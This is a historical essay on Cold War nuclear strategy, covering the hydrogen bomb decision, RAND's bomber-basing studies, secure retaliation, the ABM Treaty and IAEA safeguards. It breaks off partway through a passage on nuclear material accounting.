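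Whether this amounts to advocating preventive war has been disputed since November 1948, when newspapers reported a speech by Russell at Westminster School as a call for an immediate attack. He protested that he had only urged the democracies to be ready to use force and to let the Soviets know it. But in a private letter that spring he had written that a war would be worth fighting even if the Soviet army overran Western Europe first. In the 1950s he denied having supported preventive war, but in a 1959 television interview he said that he had, explaining that nobody can make a threat without being prepared to have the bluff called. He seems to have wanted to threaten war in the hope of avoiding it, while being willing to fight if the threat failed, so the distinction between threatening war and advocating it would have done little to reassure Soviet leaders.

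Groves similarly wrote early in 1946 that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy the atomic plants of any country that was not a firm ally before the plants became a danger.

Washington did not adopt any of these proposals. Truman said in September 1950 that preventive war was a weapon of dictators, shortly after his Navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested a war to compel peace. There is no reason to doubt the moral objection was sincere, but the military case for preventive war was also weak. The United States could have backed Russell's ultimatum with nine bombs in 1946 and fifty in 1948. Harmon's committee studied a larger attack and did not expect even that to bring surrender or keep the Soviet army out of Western Europe. NSC-68, a review of American strategy completed in April 1950, rejected a preventive attack partly on these grounds. A narrower strike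 on the Soviet atomic plants would have required knowing where they all were.

Waiting for a larger stockpile would have made the threat more impressive, but it would also have given the Soviets time to build their own bomb. And if Stalin had given in, the United States would still have had to police Soviet industry for as long as it wanted to keep its monopoly. It would have faced the inspection problem of 1946 again, this time with a government that had submitted under threat and had every reason to cheat.

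### The Soviet test of August 1949

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949. Five days later an American weather plane picked up radioactive dust east of the Kamchatka peninsula. A laboratory in Berkeley measured the decay of several radioactive elements in the dust and found that they had all formed at the same time, which showed that there had been an atomic explosion and when it had happened. Truman announced the news on September 23.

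The Soviets tested their first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. That was close to the scientists' shortest forecasts, whereas Groves had expected it to take twenty years. In July 1949, American intelligence still considered mid-1953 the most probable date for a Soviet bomb.

The scientists whose forecasts came closest were partly lucky, because they had not allowed for espionage. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had passed the Soviets the design of the plutonium bomb, and their first device closely followed it. Estimates of the time this saved range from a year or two to five years. Without spies, the monopoly might have lasted five to nine years, still far short of what Groves expected.

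### A second early choice

The Soviet test brought the hydrogen bomb back to the top of the agenda. The weapon, which its designers called the "Super," would use an atomic bomb to ignite fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. On October 5 Lewis Strauss, a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an intensive effort to build it as the way to stay ahead. As in 1945, the US government had to decide about a weapon that no rival yet had, but this time nobody was sure it would work.

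The Commission consulted its scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer. The General Advisory Committee (1949) reported on October 30 that no design could be proved without a full test, but that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years. Once the ignition problem was solved, adding more deuterium, which was cheap, would make the explosion as large as anyone wanted. The practical limit was what an aircraft could carry, and this would not apply to a bomb delivered by ship.

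The committee was considering a weapon that would release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as the existing bombs and destroy 20 to 100 times the area. The second range is smaller because much of a large explosion's energy goes into destroying the same ground more thoroughly. The area that a blast destroys grows roughly with the two-thirds power of its energy:

area ratio ≈ (energy ratio)^(2/3)

A bomb with 100 times the energy destroys an area about 22 times as large, and one with 1,000 times the energy destroys an area 100 times as large. The advisers therefore could not say whether the Super would destroy more area per dollar than ordinary atomic bombs. Its distinctive use was against very large targets, which meant the biggest cities.

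All eight members present opposed an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, but they supported further work on atomic weapons. In the same report, they asked the Commission to look urgently at ways of producing more fissile material and called for more work on atomic weapons for the battlefield. They also favored "boosted" bombs, in which a small amount of fusion improves an ordinary fission explosion.

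Six members, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wanted the United States to commit itself unconditionally to not building the Super. They thought that a weapon of unlimited power might become a weapon of genocide, and that this danger far outweighed any military advantage. They also argued that the United States did not need the Super, because if the Soviets used one, it could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. They believed that an American program would not deter a Soviet one, and that American restraint might set an example.

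The argument about retaliation was strong. It was close to Brodie's view that a country with enough bombs does not need to match its rival, and the United States had 841 by 1952. The argument that Stalin would follow an American example was weak. Acheson, by then Secretary of State, talked to both Conant and Oppenheimer and could not understand why they expected this, and Bundy found that neither ever gave a solid reason.

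In a separate opinion, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light," but they made American restraint conditional. They proposed that the president invite other countries to join in a pledge not to develop such weapons. Even without control machinery, they thought, other countries would very probably detect a test, and the United States could use its stock of atomic bombs to respond to a violation.

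### Truman's decision

The five commissioners split three to two against the Super. In a memorandum printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, they told Truman that they could not settle the question themselves. He referred it to Acheson, Lilienthal (who now chaired the Commission) and Louis Johnson, the Secretary of Defense. Meanwhile the Joint Chiefs sent him a paper arguing that it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union alone to have the weapon, and that the United States would not prevent this by choosing not to build it.

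By January 19, 1950, Truman thought the Chiefs' position made good sense. He met his three advisers for seven minutes on January 31. In Bundy's account, Truman asked whether the Russians could build the hydrogen bomb, everyone nodded, and he said that in that case the United States had no choice. He announced that day that work on the weapon would continue, and in March he secretly ordered an all-out effort.

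Truman's answer was reasonable given the choice his advisers presented, which was to race or to abstain alone. But Fermi and Rabi had suggested a third option, and there is no evidence that anyone explained it to him. One reason was secrecy, as the scientists had agreed not to discuss their advice, while Strauss and his allies lobbied hard inside the government. Truman also wanted to decide before a public debate could pressure him.

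### The proposal to postpone the first test

The design the committee had considered in 1949 turned out to be poor. Edward Teller and Stanisław Ulam found a much better one early in 1951, and the United States planned a full test for November 1952. Vannevar Bush realized that this was the last chance to keep the weapon from coming into existence, and he took his concern to Acheson.

Bush also sat on a State Department panel on disarmament that began meeting in April 1952. Oppenheimer chaired it, and the State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) list Allen Dulles of the CIA among the other members. The panel recommended postponing the test. It argued mainly that the American and Soviet governments could still agree not to test hydrogen bombs, and that each could check the other's compliance from outside its territory. It also thought that such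 a large decision should be left to the winner of the coming presidential election.

Acheson would not try to stop a program with so much technical and political momentum. According to Bundy, nobody asked Truman to delay the test for the sake of an agreement. When someone suggested, for other reasons, waiting until after the election, Truman objected that politics should not affect national security.

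On November 1, 1952, three days before the election, the United States exploded the device, called Mike, at Eniwetok in the Pacific. It released 10.4 megatons, about twice what planners had expected and more than the American stockpile of 1950 could have released. It weighed around 80 tons, so it was an experiment, not yet a usable weapon. The Soviet Union followed in August 1953 with a bomb of about 0.4 megatons that a plane could carry. But that design got most of its energy from fission and could not easily be made much more powerful. The first Soviet bomb comparable in principle to Mike came in November 1955, with a yield of about 1.6 megatons.

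### Was there a chance of mutual restraint?

Bundy thought the two countries might have missed a great opportunity. He developed Fermi and Rabi's suggestion into a ban on any thermonuclear explosion large enough to leave traces in the air beyond a country's borders. The United States had just shown it could find such traces by detecting the Soviet test of 1949. In the terms used earlier for the 1946 talks, R, the least inspection that would reassure each side, would have fallen almost to zero. Planes could have sampled the air from outside the country, so the Soviet fear of inspectors would not have prevented an agreement.

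Cheating would also have gained a country less than under the Baruch Plan, where a few hidden bombs might have been decisive. Herbert York, a physicist and former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, compared the two countries' tests and concluded that the United States could have waited for the first Soviet thermonuclear test and still caught up in time, protected by its much larger stock of atomic bombs. His book *The Advisors* gives the full comparison, and his article *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* judges Oppenheimer's committee to have been basically correct. Bundy accepted the technical argument but thought that no president could have politically survived an apparent Soviet breakthrough after choosing to hold back.

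Evidence about the Soviet program counts against the hopes of the committee's majority. Soviet physicists, including Andrei Sakharov, were working on a hydrogen bomb by 1948, well before Truman's decision. Sakharov later wrote that Stalin and Beria would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have pressed on either way. The Soviet government ordered the bomb's development in February 1950, a few weeks after Truman's announcement, so the American decision may have added urgency to work already under way.

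This evidence bears less directly on the conditional ban. A Soviet test would have released the United States from the agreement, so Stalin could not have broken the ban and benefited from American restraint for long. He still had a reason to refuse, because he was far behind in atomic bombs and hydrogen bombs offered a way to catch up, as Bush and Conant had foreseen in 1944. The two governments would also have had to agree on what to ban. Boosted bombs would have been an awkward case, because they use fusion and Oppenheimer's committee wanted them. The Soviet bomb of 1953 would have been another if the ban had covered only the largest weapons.

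Stalin probably would not have accepted a test ban, and Bundy did not claim that he would have. But the United States would have lost very little by asking in 1950. A ban would have allowed theoretical work to continue, and the Americans had no thermonuclear device ready to test until the spring of 1951. They could have spent more than a year finding out whether the Soviets were interested without delaying their own program. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, an even more modest bargain, which would have let the Soviets build atomic bombs while limiting the numbers and uses on both sides, never received serious consideration either.

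## How deterrence became a system of secure retaliation, 1954 to 1972

By the end of 1953 the United States and the Soviet Union had atomic bombs and had tested thermonuclear ones. Many people concluded that neither could attack the other. Oppenheimer compared the two countries to scorpions in a bottle, and Wohlstetter counted Churchill, Acheson, Blackett and Kennan among those who believed in some kind of atomic stalemate. If they were right, a country needed only bombs and a way to deliver them to deter an attack.

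Bombers spend most of their time on the ground, and in the early 1950s one bomb could wreck dozens of them on a single airfield. Brodie and Borden had both written in 1946 that a retaliatory force had to be able to survive an attack, but nobody had carefully checked whether the American force could.

### The study of bomber bases

In 1951 the US Air Force asked the RAND Corporation, a research organization that worked mainly for it, to study where to base its bombers. Albert Wohlstetter led the study, which RAND finished in 1953 and issued in full as a secret report the next year. The report, *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954), examined the force the Air Force expected to have between 1956 and 1961. That force consisted mainly of about 1,600 B-47 jets, which could reach a target some 1,750 nautical miles away and return without refueling.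 Soviet targets were 3,300 to more than 6,000 miles from bases in the United States, so the Air Force planned to send most of its B-47s overseas when war began.

The team compared four ways of covering the distance.

| System | Result |
|---|---|
| Bombers operate from overseas bases near the Soviet Union | Cheap to fly, but very vulnerable |
| Bombers operate from overseas bases farther back | Almost as vulnerable to atomic attack, and expensive to fly |
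| Bombers stay in the United States and refuel in the air | Much safer, but the tanker aircraft cost too much |
| Bombers stay in the United States and land briefly overseas to refuel | The best of the four |

For each system, Wohlstetter and colleagues estimated the cost of destroying the same set of Soviet industrial targets while the Soviet Union was attacking the American bases. They worked out how many Soviet bombers would get through, what would be on each base when the bombs fell and how many American aircraft would be left. Forward bases, those near the enemy, save a lot of fuel, but they look less attractive once the calculation includes an attack on them. They came out in the middle of the range on cost if the Soviet Union committed 30 bombs, but cost as much as refueling everything in the air if it committed 120.

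Even the bombers based in the United States were in danger. A single mass raid with 120 bombs could destroy 75 to 85 percent of the medium bombers if they had no adequate warning, but less than 20 percent if they did, because most could take off in time. Too many of the bases were near the edge of the planned radar network. Bombers overseas would seldom have time to take off.

The obvious remedies were disappointing because the Soviet Union could counter them. It could build more bombs in proportion to any new bases, and use bigger bombs if the Air Force spread out the aircraft on each base. Wohlstetter and colleagues thought the best protection was to have the bombers away from their bases when the bombs fell. Bombers in the United States should leave on warning, and those refueling near enemy territory should stay only two or three hours. Spending on protection could still pay for itself.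 One package of defenses for the overseas bases added 30 percent to the cost of each bomber bought but cut the cost of each bomber that survived to fight by 35 percent.

The team admitted that nobody reliably knew what the Soviet Union would be able to do in 1956. Their percentages are therefore estimates of how badly a plausible attack could hurt the force, not evidence that Moscow was planning one.

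Vick and Ashby's *Winning the Battle of the Airfields*, a history of RAND's work on the subject, credits the study with convincing Air Force leaders that the danger was urgent. But those leaders did not adopt the study's preferred solution. They expected the government to pay for tankers, and General Curtis LeMay, who ran the Strategic Air Command, did not want to depend on overseas bases. The Soviet hydrogen bomb had also made refueling bases less safe. The Air Force chose to refuel its bombers in the air, and from 1958 it kept hundreds of them on the ground ready to take off at short notice.

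### Concrete against inaccurate missiles

Evacuating bombers would not work against long-range missiles, which might arrive with three minutes' warning or none. *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* (Wohlstetter and Hoffman, 1954) estimated that about 150 Soviet missiles could destroy more than 80 percent of the American bombers, using less than a third of the bombs that American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have in 1960. With a force this vulnerable, they wrote, the United States could retaliate only by striking first, which would make both countries "trigger happy."

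Their proposed defense exploited the poor accuracy they expected of missiles. If L is the distance at which a bomb destroys its target, and C is the radius within which half of all shots land, the chance that one bomb destroys the target is

P = 1 − (1/2)^((L/C)²)

The distances below are theirs, and the probabilities follow from the formula.

| Weapon and target | L, in feet | C, in feet | Chance of destruction |
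|---|---|---|---|
| 500-kiloton missile, bomber in the open | 17,400 | 18,200 | 47% |
| Same missile, bomber in a strong underground shelter | 3,600 | 18,200 | 3% |
| Same missile, bomber in the strongest shelter considered | 600 | 18,200 | under 0.1% |
| 25-megaton bomb dropped by an aircraft, strongest shelter | 1,800 | 1,500 | 63% |

Concrete is excellent protection against a weapon that usually misses by miles. Because the ratio in the formula is squared, cutting L by a factor of five reduces the danger by much more than a factor of five. The squaring also helps the attacker when accuracy improves. If C in the second row fell to a tenth of its value, the chance of destruction would rise from 3 percent to 93 percent. Wohlstetter and Hoffman warned that their shelters might not be enough against accurate bombing, but they were thinking of aircraft. By the early 1970s American missiles were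 more accurate than that.

RAND's next large study, *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956), found that the force planned for 1960 was still open to a disarming first strike. It recommended some fifty measures and put their cost at about 5 percent of planned spending on the bomber force and its defense. RAND's staff also explained why official war games had been reassuring. The Soviet attack in those games usually devastated the United States but left its bombers able to retaliate, because the organizers had assumed that the attackers would fly into the radar network instead of around it.

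RAND's staff thought that both countries could protect their forces, and that the United States therefore could not count on destroying the Soviet force even if it struck first. They saw the possibility of protecting the American force as the most important source of stability.

### Wohlstetter's public argument

*The Delicate Balance of Terror*, published in *Foreign Affairs* early in 1959, brought the argument to a wider audience. Wohlstetter criticized the habit of matching every new Soviet weapon with a similar American one, because it confused the ability to strike first with the ability to strike back after an attack.

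He was nearly as skeptical about American remedies. A squadron of heavy bombers with its tankers might cost $500 million over five years, while the Soviet missile that could destroy it might cost $16 million. Even allowing for missiles that failed or missed, the attacker had a cost advantage of about ten to one, so dispersing squadrons to more bases was a losing competition. The Thor and Jupiter missiles the United States was sending to Europe stood close to Soviet forces and needed time to fuel. Missile submarines would survive well, but an enemy might cut their communications, and their small missiles would have trouble against enemy defenses and shelters.

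Wohlstetter also doubted that every aggressor would find retaliation unbearable. The Soviet Union had recovered even from its losses in the Second World War. A government facing defeat in a smaller war, or expecting an American attack, might decide that striking first was less risky.

Wohlstetter was too pessimistic in expecting the weight of a possible Soviet surprise attack to grow enormously in the early 1960s. Vick and Ashby list 12 American intercontinental missiles and no Soviet ones in 1960, 63 and 4 in 1961, and 631 and 100 in 1963. The columnist Joseph Alsop had predicted 1,500 Soviet missiles for 1963. In the early 1960s, Wohlstetter's analysis therefore described the Soviet position better than the American one, because the Soviet Union had a few exposed missiles and a much stronger rival.

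### Counting the survivors

The difference that basing makes is easy to calculate. Suppose a country keeps a hundred bombers on ten bases, and each attacking weapon has a 0.8 chance of destroying the base it is aimed at. If the attacker sends two weapons to each base, every base has a 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04, chance of surviving. In general, if N is the number of weapons attacked, p the chance that one shot succeeds and k the number of independent shots at each target,

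expected survivors = N × (1 − p)^k

Here that is 100 × 0.04, or four bombers, for twenty attacking weapons.

If the country instead has a hundred missiles in separate underground silos, far enough apart that one bomb cannot destroy two, the attacker needs two hundred warheads to get the same average result. If each of the attacker's missiles carries one warhead, it would use two hundred missiles to destroy about ninety-six.

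| Where the hundred weapons are | Attacking warheads | Average number surviving | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten airfields | 20 | 4 | 66% |
| A hundred silos | 200 | 4 | 2% |
| Submarines the attacker cannot find | No target to aim at | 100 | Close to zero |

The last column matters because an average of four surviving bombers is misleading. Aircraft on the same base survive or are destroyed together, so two times in three the country has no bombers left, and the rest of the time it has ten or more. When missiles are in separate silos, an attacker can almost never count on destroying all of them.

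If every missile instead carries ten warheads, each able to hit a different target, the attacker still needs two hundred warheads against the hundred silos, but twenty missiles can carry them. An attacker that started with a hundred missiles has eighty left, with 800 warheads, while the victim has about four, with forty warheads. Each missile fired now destroys nearly five, whereas before it took two to destroy one. The victim could do the same by striking first, so both governments again have a reason to attack before the other does. Multiple warheads therefore weaken a silo-based force, but they do not necessarily end deterrence, because forty warheads can still do terrible damage and the calculation does not apply to submarines at sea.

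In 1970 the United States put missiles with three separately aimed warheads into silos, and in 1971 it sent submarines to sea with missiles that could carry ten or more. Wohlstetter and Rowen (1959), in *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, had already asked whether large numbers of hardened missiles alone would make deterrence stable.

### Schelling on the fear of surprise attack

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) examined whether two rational opponents could reason their way into a war that neither wanted. He imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot.

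The earlier example of North and South gives a simplified version of the problem. North would lose ten cities if South struck first. When both countries scatter their bombers over fifty airfields, North would lose about eight cities to retaliation if it struck first. If North cared only about saving its own cities, it should strike only if it thought the chance of a Southern attack was more than 80 percent. When each country keeps its bombers on two airfields, a first strike by North almost always succeeds, and North would lose only about 0.15 of a city on average. It should then strike if it thought the chance of an attack was more than about 1.5 percent.

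In peacetime a government might reasonably put the chance below 2 percent, but it might not in a crisis or after a false radar alarm. South can do the same calculation, and if it concludes that North now puts the chance at 2 percent, it should expect an attack and strike first. Real leaders have other reasons for restraint, and they never know the odds this exactly. Still, a protected force makes it less dangerous for them to misjudge each other's intentions, because they can wait for better information without losing the ability to retaliate.

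The same reasoning led Schelling to conclude, in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, that an agreement to keep only a few weapons could leave both countries less safe than one that allowed several hundred. His example was a country that must have a hundred missiles left after an attack, when each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. If the country has 200 missiles, the attacker needs about 200 to bring it down to a hundred. If it has 400, the attacker needs about 800, and if it has 800, about 2,400. A small secret advantage could therefore be decisive under a low limit, while under a limit of 800 a country that cheated would need more than a thousand extra missiles. The result fails if missiles carry multiple warheads, because 240 missiles with ten warheads each could deliver the attacker's 2,400 shots.

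### Missiles, submarines and satellites

The force that Wohlstetter had considered so difficult to build began to appear soon after he wrote. Early American long-range missiles used liquid oxygen, which boils away, so crews had to load it just before launch. Solid fuel can stay in a missile for years. In the mid-1950s chemists found that adding a lot of powdered aluminum made solid fuel much more powerful, which made long-range solid-fuel missiles feasible. This led to Minuteman, which crews could launch from a silo within about a minute. The first Minutemen became operational in October 1962, and the United States had a thousand by 1967.

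The Polaris submarine needed even more new parts: a compact solid-fuel missile, a small thermonuclear warhead, a way to launch under water, a reactor that let the submarine stay submerged for weeks, and navigation accurate enough to fix its position. The *George Washington* began the first patrol in November 1960 with sixteen missiles. By 1967 the United States had 41 such submarines. Some were always in port, where an enemy could find them, but no attacker could expect to destroy all those at sea in a single attack.

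Reconnaissance satellites arrived at almost the same time. According to Vick and Ashby, RAND engineers had designed one as early as 1951, and their later recommendations contributed to CORONA, the first successful American system. In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 spy plane, cutting off the main source of photographs of its territory. Three months later, after about a dozen failures, CORONA succeeded when an aircraft caught a capsule of its film. By September 1961 American intelligence had cut its estimate of Soviet intercontinental missiles to between 10 and 25, still more than the four that Vick and Ashby list.

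Satellites also eased the inspection problem that had helped to defeat the Baruch Plan. In 1946, the least inspection that would reassure one side (R) was probably more than the most the other could safely allow (S). Satellites could count silos and submarines under construction without foreign inspectors on the ground. They also revealed exactly where the silos were, but the safety of a hardened silo or a submarine at sea did not depend on keeping the location of its base secret. S had therefore risen, and R had fallen because an agreement to limit large numbers of missiles needed much less inspection than one to abolish all bombs.

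The Soviet Union reached a comparable position later. Its first long-range missiles stood on a few exposed launch pads and took hours to prepare. It began putting large numbers of missiles in silos only in the mid-1960s, and its first submarines comparable to Polaris went on patrol toward the end of the decade. So for much of the 1960s secure retaliation was mainly an American capability, and historians still disagree about how safe that arrangement was.

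### How much retaliation was enough?

Once a force could survive a surprise attack, the government had to decide how large it should be. Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, wanted a standard that would help him refuse some of the Air Force's requests for more missiles. He called it assured destruction. In 1965 he defined it as the ability to absorb a surprise attack and still kill a quarter to a third of the Soviet population and destroy about two-thirds of Soviet industry. By 1968 he had lowered the requirement to a fifth to a quarter of the population and half of the industry.

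He based these figures partly on diminishing returns. His staff measured the retaliation in one-megaton warheads reaching their targets.

| Warheads delivered | Soviet deaths | Share of population | Share of industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 52 million | 21% | 72% |
| 400 | 74 million | 30% | 76% |
| 800 | 96 million | 39% | 77% |

An attack with 800 warheads instead of 400 would kill another 22 million people but destroy almost no more industry, because Soviet industry was so concentrated in cities that the first few hundred warheads would ruin most of it. Even the smallest attack in this table would kill almost twenty times as many people as Harmon's committee had expected the whole American arsenal to kill in 1949.

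The calculation shows where extra weapons stop adding much damage, but not how much damage deters a government. Nobody had any evidence that a threat to kill a fifth of the population worked better than a threat to kill a twentieth. Bundy argued in 1969 that political leaders would regard a decision that brought even one hydrogen bomb down on one of their cities as a catastrophic blunder. If he was right, McNamara's standard was far higher than it needed to be. The standard was useful mainly as a ceiling, because a country that met it had a reason to stop building, whatever its rival did.

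### Why the two governments limited missile defense

By the late 1960s both countries were working on anti-ballistic missiles, interceptors meant to destroy incoming warheads. When McNamara argued at a meeting in June 1967 against using them to defend cities, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, replied that defense was moral and offense immoral.

A hypothetical case shows what worried McNamara about missile defenses. Two countries have a thousand warheads each, and one builds defenses that can stop 150. If its rival launches all its warheads first, 850 get through, so the defenses make little difference. But if the defended country strikes first and destroys 85 percent of the rival's warheads, only 150 are left to retaliate, and the defenses can stop them all. The defenses are therefore far more useful to a country that strikes first than to one that is attacked first. The rival would have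 good reason to fear a first strike, and to build more warheads or consider striking first itself.

Building more warheads was also likely to be cheaper than intercepting them. The United States developed missiles with multiple warheads partly to overwhelm Soviet defenses that might never have worked well, and these missiles made its offensive forces more dangerous by threatening Soviet silos.

President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in May 1972. It prohibited defenses covering the whole country and allowed each side two sites with up to a hundred interceptors at each. They reduced the limit to one site each in 1974. Each government in effect agreed to leave most of its own people exposed so that the other would be confident it could retaliate. Each side verified compliance with its own satellites and other instruments and promised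 not to interfere with the other's. A nationwide defense needs very large radars that take years to build, so each side would have long warning if the other began to build one. In the 1980s American satellites found such a radar near Krasnoyarsk, and the Soviet government eventually admitted that it violated the treaty.

Donald Brennan, a strategist at the Hudson Institute, thought the reasoning perverse. He argued that a government's first duty was to protect its people, and he popularized the acronym MAD, for mutual assured destruction, to ridicule the policy. He was right that the treaty would make the disaster worse if deterrence failed. But his objection would have been much stronger if either country had known how to build a defense that worked against a determined opponent.

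The agreement on offensive missiles that accompanied the treaty froze the number of launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile. In the example of the hundred silos, adding warheads would have moved the advantage back to the attacker even if both countries kept to their limit of a hundred missiles.

### Jervis's explanation

Six years after the treaty, the political scientist Robert Jervis supplied the general theory in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978). Steps a state takes to make itself safer often make other states less safe. Those states arm in response, and everyone may end up worse off even if nobody wanted to attack. He argued that the severity of this dilemma depends on whether offense or defense has the advantage and whether other states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

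| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive forces look alike | Most dangerous: peaceful states arm and attack out of fear | States alarm one another, but all can be fairly secure |
| They look different | Aggression is tempting, but preparations give warning | Safest: states can protect themselves without threatening others |

Jervis put secure nuclear forces in the second column, where defense has the advantage, even though nobody can defend a city against nuclear weapons. A country is protected by its ability to retaliate, and both sides can have that ability at once. If missiles in submarines are cheap to protect and hard to destroy, neither side gains by striking first or has to match every weapon the other builds. By the same logic, interceptors around cities and accurate missiles aimed at silos belong with the offense, because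 they help an attacker escape retaliation.

Jervis wrote the theory after seeing the outcome, so the 1972 case illustrates the theory more than it tests it. He did not think such an arrangement guaranteed peace, and in a later essay on arms control he wrote that nobody can eliminate the possibility of war without creating a world government.

### What became known, and when

A government choosing a security system in 1946 had none of this. A clever person might have done the analytical part earlier, but other parts depended on machines that did not yet exist.

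| What arrived | Year | Years after 1946 | What it depended on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed calculation of how vulnerable bomber bases were | 1954 | 8 | Mostly analysis |
| Schelling's account of reciprocal fear | 1958 | 12 | Analysis |
| Missile submarines on patrol | 1960 | 14 | Engineering |
| Satellite photographs of Soviet forces | 1960 | 14 | Engineering |
| Solid-fuel missiles in silos | 1962 | 16 | Engineering |
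| A numerical standard for retaliation | 1965 | 19 | Judgment, with hydrogen bombs and survivable forces |
| Comparable Soviet silos and submarines | Late 1960s | About 20 to 23 | Engineering |
| A treaty limiting missile defense | 1972 | 26 | Analysis, satellites and two willing governments |
| Jervis's general theory | 1978 | 32 | Analysis, with hindsight |

The vulnerability of bombers on a few airfields could be worked out by simple multiplication, and Borden had come close to doing so in 1946. But someone who had done the calculation still would not have known whether a better arrangement was possible. That depended largely on the engineering, which well-informed people repeatedly misjudged. Vannevar Bush told a Senate committee in December 1945 that he was confident nobody would build an accurate rocket with a range of 3,000 miles for a very long time. As late as the 1950s LeMay put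 ballistic missiles last among his funding priorities, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, and doubted that Atlas, the first American intercontinental missile, would perform as promised. Other estimates were too optimistic. Wohlstetter reported that the estimated cost of one missile had risen from about $35,000 in 1949 to some $2 million in 1957.

Blackett, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist who had worked on military research during the war, wrote in 1956 that it seemed unlikely that anyone could make a hydrogen bomb small enough for an intercontinental missile. Four years later the submarine *George Washington* went to sea with sixteen thermonuclear warheads, each small enough to fit on a missile launched from under water.

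## The nonproliferation regime: partial international control, 1953 to the present

While the United States and the Soviet Union were building nuclear forces to deter each other, they also tried to keep other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. Their efforts produced the nonproliferation regime, which consists of the treaties, inspections, export rules and alliance guarantees that limit the number of nuclear-armed states. It developed gradually from 1953 and took several elements from the plans of 1946. The main difference from those plans is that governments and companies kept ownership of the mines, plants and reactors that the Atomic Development Authority would have run.

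### Atoms for Peace

On December 8, 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the UN General Assembly that the nuclear powers each give some uranium and fissile material to a new international agency. The agency would guard the material and supply it to countries that wanted it for power, medicine or farming. A country could contribute without letting anyone inspect what it kept, so the plan avoided the old quarrel over who would go first. But without inspection, other countries could not tell from a contribution how much material the contributor still had.

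Eisenhower noted another advantage in his diary two days later: the United States could give up two or three times as much material as the Soviet Union and still improve its relative position. Molotov raised a more basic objection in 1954, when he pointed out to Secretary of State John Foster Dulles that spreading power reactors would also spread the means of making plutonium for bombs.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded in Vienna in 1957, with the Soviet Union as a member. It never became much of a bank for nuclear material, because countries preferred to buy reactors and fuel directly from suppliers. Its statute lets it require some countries to deposit surplus plutonium with it, but it has never used that power. Inspection, which Eisenhower had tried to postpone, became its best-known job.

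India's 1974 nuclear test showed that a country could use aid given without inspection to make a nuclear explosive. Canada had supplied a research reactor in the 1950s, and the United States had supplied heavy water for it, in return for promises of peaceful use. India made the device with plutonium extracted from the reactor's fuel and called the explosion peaceful.

### The treaty and its bargain

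Ireland began pressing the United Nations for an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958. The two superpowers argued for years over whether West Germany might share control of NATO's weapons, then settled the matter and together wrote most of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The treaty opened for signature on July 1, 1968, and came into force in March 1970.

The Nonproliferation Treaty treats five countries as nuclear-weapon states because they had exploded a bomb before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. They promise not to help others get the bomb and to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament. All other members promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspection of all their nuclear material. In return, the treaty recognizes their right to peaceful nuclear technology. Any member may leave on three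 months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests.

In 1946 Gromyko rejected a plan that set no date for the end of the American arsenal. The NPT also sets no date for its five nuclear-armed members to disarm, yet nearly every country without the bomb accepted it. Most of these countries could not hope to match a superpower, but many worried about a neighbor, so smaller states could gain from the treaty even if the five never disarmed. Argentina and Brazil, for example, each had reason to do without a bomb if the other did, and in 1991 they set up a joint agency whose inspectors check both countries' nuclear plants.

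The treaty also has the weakness that Franck and colleagues found in their second method of control. A member may legally build an enrichment plant, accumulate material under inspection, then give notice and leave.

### How safeguards work

Safeguards are accounting and inspection meant to detect the diversion of nuclear material to weapons. An operator reports how much material it has, what comes in and what goes out. Inspectors compare the operator's records with their own measurements, put seals on containers and leave cameras running between visits. In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 inspections and other checks in the field, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

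The system aims to detect the loss of a "significant quantity," roughly the amount from which a country might be able to make one bomb, allowing for some waste. It also aims to detect the loss in time for other governments to react, so the Agency checks material more often if a country could quickly turn it into a weapon.

| Material | Significant quantity | Rough time to make bomb parts | Time allowed for detection |
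|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | Days to weeks | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20 percent uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | Days to weeks | One month |
| Plutonium still inside used reactor fuel | 8 kg | One to three months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | Three months to a year | One year |

These figures leave room for a country to cheat. The Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg of plutonium, and a good modern design needs less. A country that had built and tested everything except the core might also finish a bomb within the month allowed for detection.

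Accounting is easiest at a power reactor, where inspectors can count fuel assemblies. A plant that handles powder, liquid or gas has to measure its material, and every measurement has an error. Inspectors calculate

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

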